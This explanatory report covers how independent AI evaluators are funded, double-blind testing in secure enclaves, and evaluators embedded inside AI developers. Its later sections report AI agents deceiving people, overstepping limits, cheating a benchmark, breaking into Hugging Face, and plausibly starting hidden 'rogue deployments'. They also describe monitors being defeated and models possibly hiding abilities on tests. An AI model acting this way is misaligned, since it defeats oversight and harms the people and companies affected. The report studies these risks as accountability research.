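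Almost anyone can afford small experiments. Training a one-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens takes about 83 GPU-hours, or $210. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal et al., 2024) surveyed academic researchers about their hardware and then measured what it could train. Four GPUs could reproduce Pythia-1B, an open research model, in 18 days. Its developers had used 64 GPUs for three days, which is more than twice as many GPU-days. The survey covered only 50 researchers and did not ask specifically about safety nonprofits. The results suggest that academics can train useful small models if they are willing to wait, but 18 days per run is slow for an experiment that may need ten runs.

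### Free credits from developers

The most direct source of compute for testing closed models is the developer. METR lists Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that have given it access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. According to Brundage, five companies had offered AVERI credits by its launch in January 2026: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab. A later list in MINT Research's news digest, *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, adds Microsoft.

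These gifts can be large. The attacker who stole one of METR's keys in March 2026 used about $600,000 worth of credits in three weeks, enough to run the test suite in the first budget 31 times. The credits cost the developer less than their list price, which includes its profit, and using spare capacity on a machine adds little to the cost of running it.

Smaller groups get much less. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program offered up to $1,000 of credits under the terms it published in 2025. The company reviewed applications once a quarter, so an applicant could wait three months. At $14 a run, $1,000 pays for 71 of the suite's 1,368 runs.

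Credits are also easy to withdraw. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes an earlier statement by METR that companies had provided credits and some non-public access without any formal arrangement or commitment. An evaluator in this position can't safely plan a year's work around a particular model. Credits also cover only what the developer's interface allows, which seldom includes activations and never includes training a comparison model from scratch.

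### Philanthropic grants

Grants are more flexible, because the recipient can spend them on staff, API use or rented GPUs. METR has been very successful at raising them. In October 2024, the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, raised about $38 million for a collaboration between METR and the research organisation RAND. About $17 million of this was for METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). A year later, METR said that its three main programmes could each use about $5 million in 2026, or about $15 million in total. In August 2026, it announced commitments of around $71 million from the previous six months, nearly five times that amount. The commitments may be spread over several years, but METR can clearly afford ordinary API access now.

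Other groups work on smaller budgets. When AVERI launched, it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted to operate for two years with 14 staff. The full amount would come to about $460,000 per employee per year for salaries, compute and all other expenses.

Funders sometimes pay for compute separately from general support. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $600,000 grant in July 2026 for Epoch AI's compute budget from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, that would be enough to rent 27 GPUs for a year or train 15 models like those in *Deep Ignorance*. In October, Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI a further $22.7 million in general support.

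Depending on a few donors is also risky. Coefficient Giving accounts for about 96% of the money on Epoch AI's list, which covers donations of $70,000 or more and leaves out client fees. If Coefficient Giving changed its priorities, Epoch AI would have to replace most of that money. AVERI said at its launch that no donor provided a majority of its funds, and METR names more than a dozen supporters. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, called philanthropy unpredictable and too small to support a growing field. METR has since raised enough to weaken the second point in its own case, but a new group without its reputation still faces much the same problem.

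### Public computing programmes

Several government programmes give researchers free computing time. They suit work on open-weight models, because researchers can't run a model on a public supercomputer unless the developer releases its weights.

| Programme | What it offers | Who it is for |
|---|---|---|
| US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot, since January 2024 | Time on government-funded supercomputers, plus credits and tools donated by companies | Researchers and educators at US institutions, including nonprofits |
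| UK AI Research Resource | Isambard-AI in Bristol, with 5,448 Nvidia GPUs, and Dawn in Cambridge, with about 1,000 Intel ones | UK researchers and smaller companies |
| EU AI Factories | Shares of European supercomputers at 19 sites selected by October 2025 | Mainly start-ups and smaller companies, with separate calls for science |
| CalCompute, California | Nothing yet | To be decided |

The National Science Foundation, which leads the NAIRR pilot, aimed the pilot's first call at research on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. Applicants describe a project and the resources it needs, and reviewers choose among the proposals. That works for a planned study, but an evaluator who has two weeks with an unreleased model can't wait for a review panel. A British organisation such as Apollo Research would also need an American partner to apply.

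The British programme has a simpler route for modest requests, which in 2025 offered up to 10,000 GPU-hours over three months. That is about five GPUs running continuously, which is enough for many interpretability experiments but not quite enough to train one *Deep Ignorance* model. The government also promised its own safety institute priority access when it announced the programme in 2023. In 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, which offers outside researchers grants of up to £1 million and cloud credits from Amazon. Small groups may find this more useful than a supercomputer allocation, since a grant also pays someone to run the experiments.

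Public machines like Isambard-AI are far from capable of frontier training. At the speed assumed in the third budget, all 5,448 of its GPUs together could train a *Deep Ignorance* model in about three hours, but would need about seven years of exclusive use for a run the size of Grok 4's.

The European programme divides awards by size and processes applications for the smallest ones fastest. Its main purpose is to help European companies build AI products, so a safety nonprofit usually has to apply as a scientific project or join a company or university that qualifies. CalCompute, a public computing cluster in California, is still at the planning stage. The state's SB 53, signed in September 2025, set up a group to design the cluster and report by 1 January 2027, and construction will depend on state funding.

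There is little sign that the best-known safety organisations rely on any of these programmes. METR and Epoch AI don't list any of them as supporters, and Brundage didn't name any when he listed AVERI's supporters at its launch. Such lists may omit free computing time, although METR's does mention free tokens. University groups are more likely to use the programmes, because they can already apply through their institutions and their work is easier to schedule months ahead.

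For studying model internals, a shared service can be more efficient than giving every group its own GPUs. The National Deep Inference Fabric, led by Northeastern University with $9 million from the National Science Foundation, keeps large open-weight models loaded on shared machines. Researchers write code that reads or changes a model's activations, send it to the service and get back the results. Many users can share one copy of a model, so a researcher with a ten-minute experiment doesn't have to rent 16 GPUs for a day. However, users depend on the service's choice of models, and heavy retraining still needs separate hardware.

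### What evaluators will accept from developers

METR and AVERI refuse money from developers but accept free compute, although either can influence an evaluator. METR is funded by donations, and it also refuses those made or directed by employees of frontier developers. Its policy is to disclose any remaining conflicts of interest in its assessments.

AVERI refuses cash from developers' executives, according to MINT Research, but it accepts donations from their other employees. Brundage told Kahn that these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. They may also own shares in their employer that could lose value after a bad audit. METR's stricter rule avoids this problem, but it also turns away people who know the companies well and may want to see them scrutinised.

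| Type of organisation | Accepts from developers | Refuses |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Access and free tokens | Payment, and gifts from frontier-company employees |
| AVERI | API credits, and gifts from employees who aren't executives | Cash from the companies or their executives |
| Epoch AI | Fees for consulting and evaluations | Outside control over what it publishes |
| Paid contractors | Fees from the client | Varies with the contract |

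Epoch AI's clients have included OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. It says it aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants do, so that it doesn't subsidise its clients, and to keep full editorial independence over anything it can publish. It also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, so it has a financial interest in the industry even without client work. ARC Prize, which runs a set of reasoning benchmarks, accepts donations from AI labs and says they don't affect its results. The donors have agreed to its standard testing policy.

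Contractors' fees can be much larger than any gift of credits, and a contractor that loses a client may have to dismiss staff. This is true of specialist testers and of large consultancies such as Accenture, which has a contract with Anthropic. Their findings may still be accurate, since a company that wants to fix its security has a good reason to hire a demanding tester. The risk of biased findings is greater when the company wants a report to show to customers or regulators, because it then benefits more from a favourable result than from an accurate one.

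Credits raise a milder version of the problem, because an evaluator can't use them to pay salaries and staff gain nothing personally from a larger allowance. METR's $71 million in commitments would cover the $19,000 test suite thousands of times over, so losing free tokens would not put it out of business. Early access to unreleased models would be much harder to replace, because it isn't on any public price list. A rule against cash removes one means of pressure, but a developer could still deny an unwelcome evaluator access to its next model.

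### The lesson from financial auditing

In the early 2000s the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions of dollars in consulting fees from Enron, the energy company whose accounts it was auditing. Koivula and Tlaie write that the firm ignored signs of fraud rather than risk upsetting a valuable client. Enron then collapsed, and thousands of people lost their jobs and pensions.

Auditors face pressures besides fees. They may, for example, hope to work for the client one day. *Outsider Oversight*, a paper on how to organise AI audits, cites past cases of auditors compromised by who selected, paid or employed them. Brundage and colleagues also warn about firms that get most of their revenue from a few large clients. This risk looks greater in frontier AI than in accountancy, since only a handful of companies train the most capable models. A specialist auditor that lost one of them as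 a client could lose a fifth of its market.

After Enron and other scandals, the United States introduced new rules and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for AI that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They note that conflicts of interest persisted in accountancy after the reforms, so supervision reduces the problem but does not remove its source.

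The same weakness appears in proposals for private organisations to certify AI developers. The Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically select and pay the body that certifies them. Connecticut's pilot programme would allow up to five such bodies, whose approval would help a company defend itself in court. This legal benefit gives companies more reason to look for a lenient certifier, and certifiers more reason to compete on leniency.

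### Other ways to pay auditors

Koivula and Tlaie want frontier developers to pay into a common fund run by an independent nonprofit. The nonprofit would choose and pay the assessors, set minimum qualifications, and rotate assessors so that none became too close to one developer. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. In 2025 they estimated that this would be roughly $10 million to $50 million for a leading company, in the same range as the cost of a large American company's financial audit.

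The rule would raise more now, about $360 million to $370 million, if it applied to all the capital spending that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta planned for 2026. That is five times METR's recent commitments, but it is an upper estimate for those four companies because some of the spending is unrelated to AI. Developers such as Anthropic rent much of their computing from cloud companies, so the rule could charge a data centre's owner for risks created by its tenant. A levy on the developer's total computing costs would be fairer.

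Pooling money makes it harder for any one company to punish a critical assessor. But the companies could still act together against an assessor if they helped write the eligibility rules, and a voluntary contributor could threaten to leave the fund. Competitors that organise a shared fund may also face antitrust problems, which is one reason Koivula and Tlaie want an independent body to administer it.

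Brundage has also suggested a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select". The developer would still pay for its audit, but someone else would choose the auditor. The best evidence for this comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year field experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Under the existing system, plants chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had some of their readings checked. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

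The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from no longer letting plants choose their auditors. Random checks were possible because a second inspector could measure the same chimney. Nobody has an equally good way to check an auditor's claim that a model isn't deceptive. A central body would also struggle to assign AI auditors at random, because so few groups can do the work and each specialises. A developer that disliked its assigned auditor could still be slow to cooperate.

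Insurers could choose and pay auditors instead. Brundage and colleagues think insurers have strong reasons to want an accurate audit, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. The AI Underwriting Company, which specialises in insuring AI, has donated to AVERI. Yet a flaw in one widely used model could cause losses for many customers at once, which makes the risk much harder to insure than separate car accidents. Koivula and Tlaie therefore think the incentive would also depend on strong liability laws. An insurer that excluded the worst disasters from its policies would have little reason to pay anyone to look for those risks.

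Public money would free evaluators from relying on fees and donors, and some already receive it. METR's supporters include the UK's AI Security Institute, and it earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office on loss-of-control risks. A regulator could also collect a levy from developers and use it to hire private auditors. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments should do most of the auditing themselves, because governments have difficulty recruiting experts and keeping up with the technology. They would also rather not concentrate power over AI in one institution. Political priorities can change with an election, and a government that wants its companies to win a technological race may be no more willing than they are to fund an audit that delays them.

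Brundage and colleagues don't endorse any one payment model, because there is little evidence on how the alternatives work. They do say that money for audits at the third Assurance Level and above must not come from the company being audited. They consider those levels unfeasible today, so the rule still allows developers to pay for any audit that could take place now.

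## Can a model be tested without either side revealing its secrets?

An evaluator with enough money and compute still has to decide where to run a test of a closed model, and both obvious choices expose one side's secrets. If the evaluator sends its questions through the developer's interface, the developer can read them. If the test runs on the evaluator's machines, the developer has to hand over the model's weights. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say they know of no developer that has given an outsider readable frontier weights so that a test could stay secret.

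The questions can then end up in training data by accident, for example if old server logs go into a new dataset. According to Trask and colleagues, earlier research found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of 31 models. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for chips that can prove how their owners use them, raises the possibility that a dishonest developer who knows the test could train a model to behave safely only on the test tasks, or to hide its abilities on them.

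Developers have usually dealt with this through contracts and promises not to log an evaluator's questions. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Google DeepMind's Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write that such measures have long kept outside tests confidential, but an evaluator has no way to confirm this. Keeping a test off the internet doesn't fully solve the problem either. Scale AI developed 600 chemistry questions with the US government's CAISI (since renamed CAISSI) and withheld them so that models couldn't learn them, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. If an evaluator puts such questions to a closed model through its public interface, their secrecy depends on the developer.

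A trusted third party can hold both the model and the test. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a programme in which developers submit models and NIST runs them on hidden datasets, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. Both sides must trust NIST, which may be difficult for a developer with an unreleased model. Secure enclaves are meant to reduce how much anyone has to trust the machine's operator.

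### How a secure enclave works

A customer who rents a cloud computer normally has to trust its owner not to read the customer's data while the machine processes it, and not to run different software from what the customer requested and return false results. A secure enclave is hardware designed to make both abuses very difficult.

The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip. The chip uses these numbers to derive a private key, which it uses to sign messages, and a public key, which anyone can use to check the signatures. The manufacturer publishes certificates for the public keys, so an outsider can tell a genuine chip from an imitation. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. Someone at the cloud company who physically inspected the memory would find only encrypted data.

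Attestation guards against substituted software. As each layer of software loads, the enclave computes a hash of it, a short string that changes if the software changes. The chip signs a report containing the hashes, and the user compares them with the expected values before sending any data. The user also supplies a random number for the chip to include, which shows that the report isn't a copy of an old one.

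A matching hash does not protect users if the agreed software sends data to the cloud company, or lets an administrator log in and change it after attestation. Users therefore need to be able to read the source code and rebuild the software from it. If the build process is reproducible, every honest rebuild gives the same hash, and a single person who gets a different one can expose a substitution. The chip's firmware is closed, so users have to trust the manufacturer for that layer.

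According to Trask and colleagues, the cloud company and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to defeat these protections. Researchers have also found technical weaknesses. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) cites attacks that infer secrets from patterns in encrypted memory, send malicious interrupts to the processor or make two memory addresses refer to the same place. Users can refuse to send data to a chip with outdated firmware, but this protects them only from flaws the manufacturer has already fixed. Some cryptographic methods can prove, without trusted hardware, that a model ran correctly, but Schnabl and colleagues describe them as orders of magnitude slower.

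### Protecting two parties from each other

An ordinary enclave protects one customer's data from the cloud company. In a safety test, the model's owner and the tester also need protection from each other. Encryption alone can't provide this, because the enclave has to decrypt both the model and the questions to run the test. Whichever side wrote the program that handles them could make it copy the other side's secrets.

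Computer scientists illustrate a solution with two millionaires who want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short program that takes both balances, outputs the name of the richer person and deletes everything. Each reads the program, uses attestation to check that the enclave is running it, and only then sends their balance.

A model test is harder because the program itself contains secrets. The developer's inference code, which uses the weights to turn a question into an answer, can reveal how the company built the model. The grading code may reveal what the evaluator is looking for. Neither side wants to show the other all its code, but neither can safely approve code it hasn't read.

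Trask and colleagues get around this by breaking secret code down into operations that aren't secret. A language model mostly adds and multiplies large arrays of numbers, using functions from open-source libraries such as PyTorch. The way these functions are arranged may be valuable, but the functions are public, and anyone can check which of them can send data over a network.

The developer can therefore black out parts of its code, and a program called syft-restrict checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list. The evaluator doesn't learn what the hidden code computes, but knows that the code can't send the questions out of the enclave. The evaluator can hide parts of its own code in the same way. The list for that code must also exclude functions that would expose the developer's secrets, because a grading program that could read the weights might copy pieces of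 them into its results.

### The August 2026 pilot

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first use of this approach on a closed commercial model. Two evaluators separately tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI used questions from MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute used its own questions on harmful content in Singapore's context. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, supplied the program PySyft to coordinate the tests.

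Trask and colleagues describe the procedure in seven steps:

1. The developer prepares the weights and inference code, and the evaluator prepares the questions and grading code.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. This party can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers over it.
3. Each party asks the enclave for a signed hash of its software.
4. If necessary, the parties exchange mock versions of the model and test, so that each can write code that will work with the other's.
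5. Each party uploads its real material, with any secret code blacked out.
6. Each party reviews the other's visible code, checks that the hidden parts use only permitted functions, and approves or rejects the computation.
7. If both approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whichever party or parties they agreed on beforehand.

AVERI's questions came from a reserve set for AILuminate, MLCommons' safety benchmark, and no model had ever processed them. They covered chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Google loaded the model's weights into an enclave on its own cloud. The enclave combined a protected Intel processor with one Nvidia H100 GPU. AVERI encrypted the questions and decrypted the model's responses, which its staff then graded.

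OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that neither evaluator could see the weights and that Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the responses. AVERI, which took no payment for the work, then gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures, according to MINT Research's *AVERI tested Gemini on prompts Google was never allowed to see*, and nobody published a safety score.

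An evaluator reporting a failure has to balance secrecy against usefulness. The developer could fix the failure most easily if it saw the exact question and response, but the evaluator would then have to retire the question. A general description, such as a weakness on indirect requests about poisons, keeps the question secret but gives the developer less information.

Without a score, the public also learned nothing from the pilot about how safe Gemini was. An enclave can keep a test uncontaminated, but it doesn't oblige anyone to publish the result. Trask and colleagues mention a frontier developer that tried 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published the best score. A company could be just as selective with double-blind tests unless it agreed in advance to publish every result.

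### What AVERI had to take on trust

The pilot didn't fully follow its design. Gemini's inference code uses Google's proprietary functions, and replacing them all with open-source ones would have taken too much engineering work, so AVERI could not inspect all the code or confirm that every hidden part used only permitted functions. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted it. The list of permitted functions is supposed to guarantee that hidden code can't leak the questions. Without that guarantee for some of the code, AVERI had to rely on Google's good faith and the enclave's other protections.

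Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. The source code of the enclave's operating system is open, Google publishes the expected hashes, and outsiders have validated the build process. But outsiders can't reproduce a build exactly because each one includes private signing keys.

Google owned the model, ran the cloud and vouched for the enclave, and it might have benefited from seeing the questions. If it were dishonest, it could in principle have approved a false attestation report without help from Intel or Nvidia. This weakens the argument that a cloud company would need the chip manufacturer's help to cheat, which is most reassuring when the cloud company has no interest in the data. There is no evidence that Google cheated, and an evaluator could reduce the risk by using a competitor's cloud or checking the chip manufacturers' certificates directly.

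Everyone who might have found fault with the system had helped to run it. *Double Blind Evals* has 30 authors. Half list Google as an affiliation, and most of the others work for AVERI, OpenMined, MLCommons or the Singapore institute. Google was also an early funder of OpenMined. The paper describes no attempt by outside security experts to extract the questions or the weights, which would test the protections much better than a run in which everybody cooperated.

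The pilot is still an improvement on sending questions through an ordinary interface with a promise not to log them. The most likely leak is probably an accident, such as someone adding a forgotten log to a training dataset. An enclave that encrypts the questions and shuts down after the test makes such accidents much less likely. The pilot offered weaker protection against deliberate cheating by Google.

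### Earlier trials and the cost of agreement

OpenMined had tried a similar test in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the test, which used public stand-ins for the secret material. A team at the University of Cambridge built *Attestable Audits* in 2025 for a somewhat different purpose, to let users of an AI product verify that its model had passed an audit.

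| | 2024 trial | *Attestable Audits* (2025) | 2026 pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, a small public model | Llama-3.1-8B, open-weight, in compressed form | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, closed |
| Test | Five rows of a public biology dataset | 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks | Secret prompts from MLCommons and Singapore |
| Enclave | Nvidia H100 GPU on Microsoft's cloud | Ordinary processor on Amazon's cloud | Nvidia H100 GPU on Google's cloud |
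| Code | Both parties could read all of it, including the model's architecture | Open-source, with a sandbox for secret code | Partly hidden |

The 2024 trial involved no secret material, but it ran on a cloud that belonged to neither party, which was a better arrangement than the 2026 pilot's. The test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, almost all of it spent on preparation and approval, even though everyone was on the same call. Moving the material into the enclave, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds, or 4% of the total.

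For the 2026 pilot, Trask and colleagues again name legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck. They put the computing overhead at less than 5%, based on Nvidia's own measurements of the H100. On a $19,000 computing bill, that would be less than $950, probably much less than a few days of work by lawyers and security engineers would cost. They hope that standard procedures will eventually make checking an enclave as easy as looking for the lock icon in a web browser. For now, the legal work and code review are hardest for small safety organisations, which seldom have lawyers and cryptographers on staff.

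Computing was much more expensive in *Attestable Audits*, because its enclave had no GPU. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on an ordinary GPU, about 48 times as much. Most of the difference came from using a CPU instead of a GPU, which made each token 21.7 times as expensive even without an enclave. The enclave roughly doubled that cost. It produced fewer than two tokens per second, compared with 202 on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expected GPU enclaves to bring the total down to as little as five times the ordinary cost.

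Memory was also limited, so the researchers compressed the model to four bits per parameter. The compressed model answered 51.4% of questions correctly on a general-knowledge benchmark, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model. Their system can prove that a compressed model came from a particular original, but not that the two behave alike, so a safety result for one may not apply to the other.

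The most useful idea in *Attestable Audits* is a permanent link between a test result and the model that produced it. After the test, the enclave creates a signed record:

record = signature of [hash of model, hash of test code, hash of test data, result]

The record goes into a public log. When someone later uses the model, it runs in another enclave, which checks that the model's hash matches the one in the record. The user receives the answer with proof that it came from the audited model. This would detect a developer that had one version audited and sold another, but the developer would have to serve customers from enclaves.

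*Double Blind Evals* describes no comparable check that the weights in the enclave were those behind Google's public product. An evaluator who can't see the weights could get some evidence by sending the same harmless questions to the enclave and the public product and comparing the answers. This wouldn't rule out small differences, but it would make a crude substitution harder.

Schnabl and colleagues also suggest repeating an audit on hardware from several manufacturers, so that readers could choose which result to trust. But every machine would receive the same secrets, so an attacker would need to break into only one of them.

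### Which audits could use it

The method suits tests with a fixed list of questions and short answers. The evaluator can write the whole test in advance, both parties can approve the code once, and the results needn't reveal much about the model. Isaac and colleagues expect it to matter most for cybersecurity tests and for tests by government bodies, whose questions may be sensitive.

Fixed tests could also run on checkpoints during training, as *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes. That would improve on the simplest version of Apollo's training-run assessments, in which the developer runs the evaluator's tests and so sees them.

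The strongest models are harder to test this way because they are so large. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which Google described as the fastest and cheapest model in its family, had been generally available for about a year before the pilot. It fitted on one GPU with 80 GB of memory, whereas a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13. Trask and colleagues name encrypted clusters of many GPUs as their next goal. Spreading a model across a cluster creates new ways for information to leak, because the timing of messages between GPUs can reveal something about the model's design.

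Long agent tasks are also difficult to run in an enclave, because it protects secrets partly by restricting communication with the outside. An agent may need to spend hours installing software, browsing websites or attacking a simulated network. Putting the whole simulated environment inside the enclave would help, but both parties would then have much more code to review.

Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could make cybersecurity tests safer, since a model that tampered with its sandbox would change the software's hash and the enclave would halt. This would require checking the software continually during the test, because an intruder can alter it after the chip has signed the hash. An enclave also wouldn't have prevented the break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, which resulted from a misunderstanding about internet access. Attestation confirms that an enclave is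 running the agreed software, so it wouldn't detect a fault in the configuration the parties agreed on.

For interpretability, the difficulty is deciding what may leave the enclave. Raw activations reveal a lot about a model, and an evaluator who can't see its architecture may not know which values to request. The lie-detection experiments by Goyal, Cen and Ho suggest a compromise in which the evaluator would run a trained probe on one hidden layer inside the enclave and receive only the probe's score for each response. Nobody in these trials tried this, and the evaluator would still need a probe that works on the model being tested.

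Enclaves could help answer narrow questions about training data. A program could search a developer's data for an evaluator's test questions and return only the number of matches, so that neither side saw the other's text. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data* describes how OpenMined and EleutherAI demonstrated a way for outsiders to query a non-public training dataset without seeing the sensitive data or the model. But an enclave can only search what the developer uploads. If the developer left out part of the data, attestation would confirm that the program had searched the rest but would not reveal the omission.

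Broader reviews of training data depend on evaluators reading examples, noticing something odd and changing the question. If each change needed a new approval as slow as the one in the 2024 trial, an evaluator who revised an analysis 40 times would spend about 18 hours on approvals, and both parties would have to stay connected throughout.

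## What happens when evaluators work inside a company?

Embedded evaluators can examine an odd record and use what they find to decide what to ask next, because they work on the developer's equipment and near its staff. Secure enclaves are poorly suited to this kind of investigation.

GovAI, a nonprofit that researches AI policy, argues in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) that embedded evaluators are well suited to assessing risks that depend on how a developer uses and supervises its own models. Testing a model from outside before release reveals little about these risks. GovAI also expects embedding to allow stronger security controls.

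### Three arrangements compared

METR worked under three different arrangements in 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, assessed the danger from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In August, METR and Redwood Research reported on how OpenAI's agents had broken into the software company Hugging Face in July. In October, METR placed a team inside Anthropic.

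| | Frontier Risk Report | Hugging Face investigation | Placement at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | METR staff, one of whom had worked inside Anthropic | Two from METR, one from Redwood | Six from METR |
| Time | February to March; three weeks for the researcher inside Anthropic | Six days over three visits | Standing, from October |
| Systems | Most capable internal models, with reasoning text, and selected non-public information | Internal records and transcripts, but no queries to the main model involved | Tools and systems roughly like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors |
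| Staff | Companies answered a questionnaire | OpenAI supplied a technical contact | Anthropic encourages staff to share information |
| Limits on the questions | Only agents deliberately causing harm inside the company | Seven questions agreed beforehand | No access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| Right to publish | Without the companies' approval | Yes, after feedback from OpenAI | Without Anthropic's approval |
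| Redactions | Companies decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose | OpenAI could remove any non-public information | Narrow categories, which METR can dispute in public |

The Frontier Risk Report relied largely on what the companies supplied. METR concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. The agents could not have hidden a large one from a company actively looking for it, or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

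METR also found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or appear to finish. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power. The Hugging Face attack fits this pattern. The agents were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

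The only part of METR's report that came from inside a company was a test of Anthropic's monitoring software, which an Anthropic employee had arranged separately. A METR researcher spent three weeks playing a misbehaving AI and defeated the existing monitors with modest effort. METR still thinks current models would find this very hard, because a model has to work out its plan in reasoning text that a monitor can read, whereas nobody was monitoring the researcher's notes.

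This argument depends on the models' architecture. METR used information from the companies to conclude that none of their best models could carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. Architecture is now off limits to METR's team at Anthropic. Anthropic could still make a general statement about whether its newest model has the same limitation, but METR would be less able to check it.

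Some of the other evidence came from the companies' statements. They told METR that they had not deliberately trained their models' reasoning to look legible, and they reported some incidents privately. A company that withheld an embarrassing incident would have looked safer than it was. METR acknowledged that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

### Six days at OpenAI

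The Hugging Face investigators had access to records of a real incident, but very little time. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI. According to a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, they received a more complete set of transcripts only on their third visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. If they had finished on schedule, they would have drawn their conclusions from less complete records.

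There was also too much material for three people to read, so the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They described the agents' judgement as significantly worse than that of human researchers. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes one of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. With more days, the investigators could have checked more by hand.

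*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* notes that the investigators could not query the main model at all. Transcripts could show what the agents had done and how they had explained it, but the investigators could not rerun the model to test whether it would do the same under slightly different instructions.

OpenAI redacted non-public information from the finished report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after hearing from OpenAI, but said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. They also disclosed that their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting had been influenced by concern that a harsh experience might deter developers from inviting evaluators after the next serious incident.

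In this case, the evaluators themselves acknowledged this kind of pressure, although they stood by their findings. Critics usually infer it from evaluators' incentives. METR had taken no payment from OpenAI.

### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced the placement of six METR employees. They have company hardware and office space. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

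The placement is part of a three-tier system that Anthropic is developing, which Reuters described in a report carried by NDTV:

| Tier | Access | Publication | Known evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Material for a narrowly defined investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; the evaluator can publicly challenge redactions | None named |
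| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It has already published a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current review.

Giving a new partner a small task first is reasonable because outsiders need time to learn how a company's systems work. This is a weaker reason to restrict publication. An evaluator that hopes to move up a tier has a reason to avoid upsetting the company while the company can still block its report. Anthropic could limit access at first and still let the evaluator publish its conclusions, with confidential details removed.

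Faculty's position is less clear. In September, Anthropic named the AI business, owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. The planned work covers model evaluations, adversarial testing (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) and assessments of whether models behave as intended. Anthropic was still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report. In October, Anthropic described all its partnerships except the one with METR as early-stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

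Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work. CNBC (2026) reports that Anthropic justified this by saying the work was urgent, and that it would prefer pooled or government funding in the long run. A critical report by Faculty could strain the joint business group that Accenture and Anthropic have run since December 2025.

The arrangement also seems inconsistent with Anthropic's own criteria. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, evaluators must be independent of the developer, for example by not owning its shares or receiving its funding. METR meets that standard, but Faculty apparently does not, because it is a paid contractor.

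### The dispute over publication

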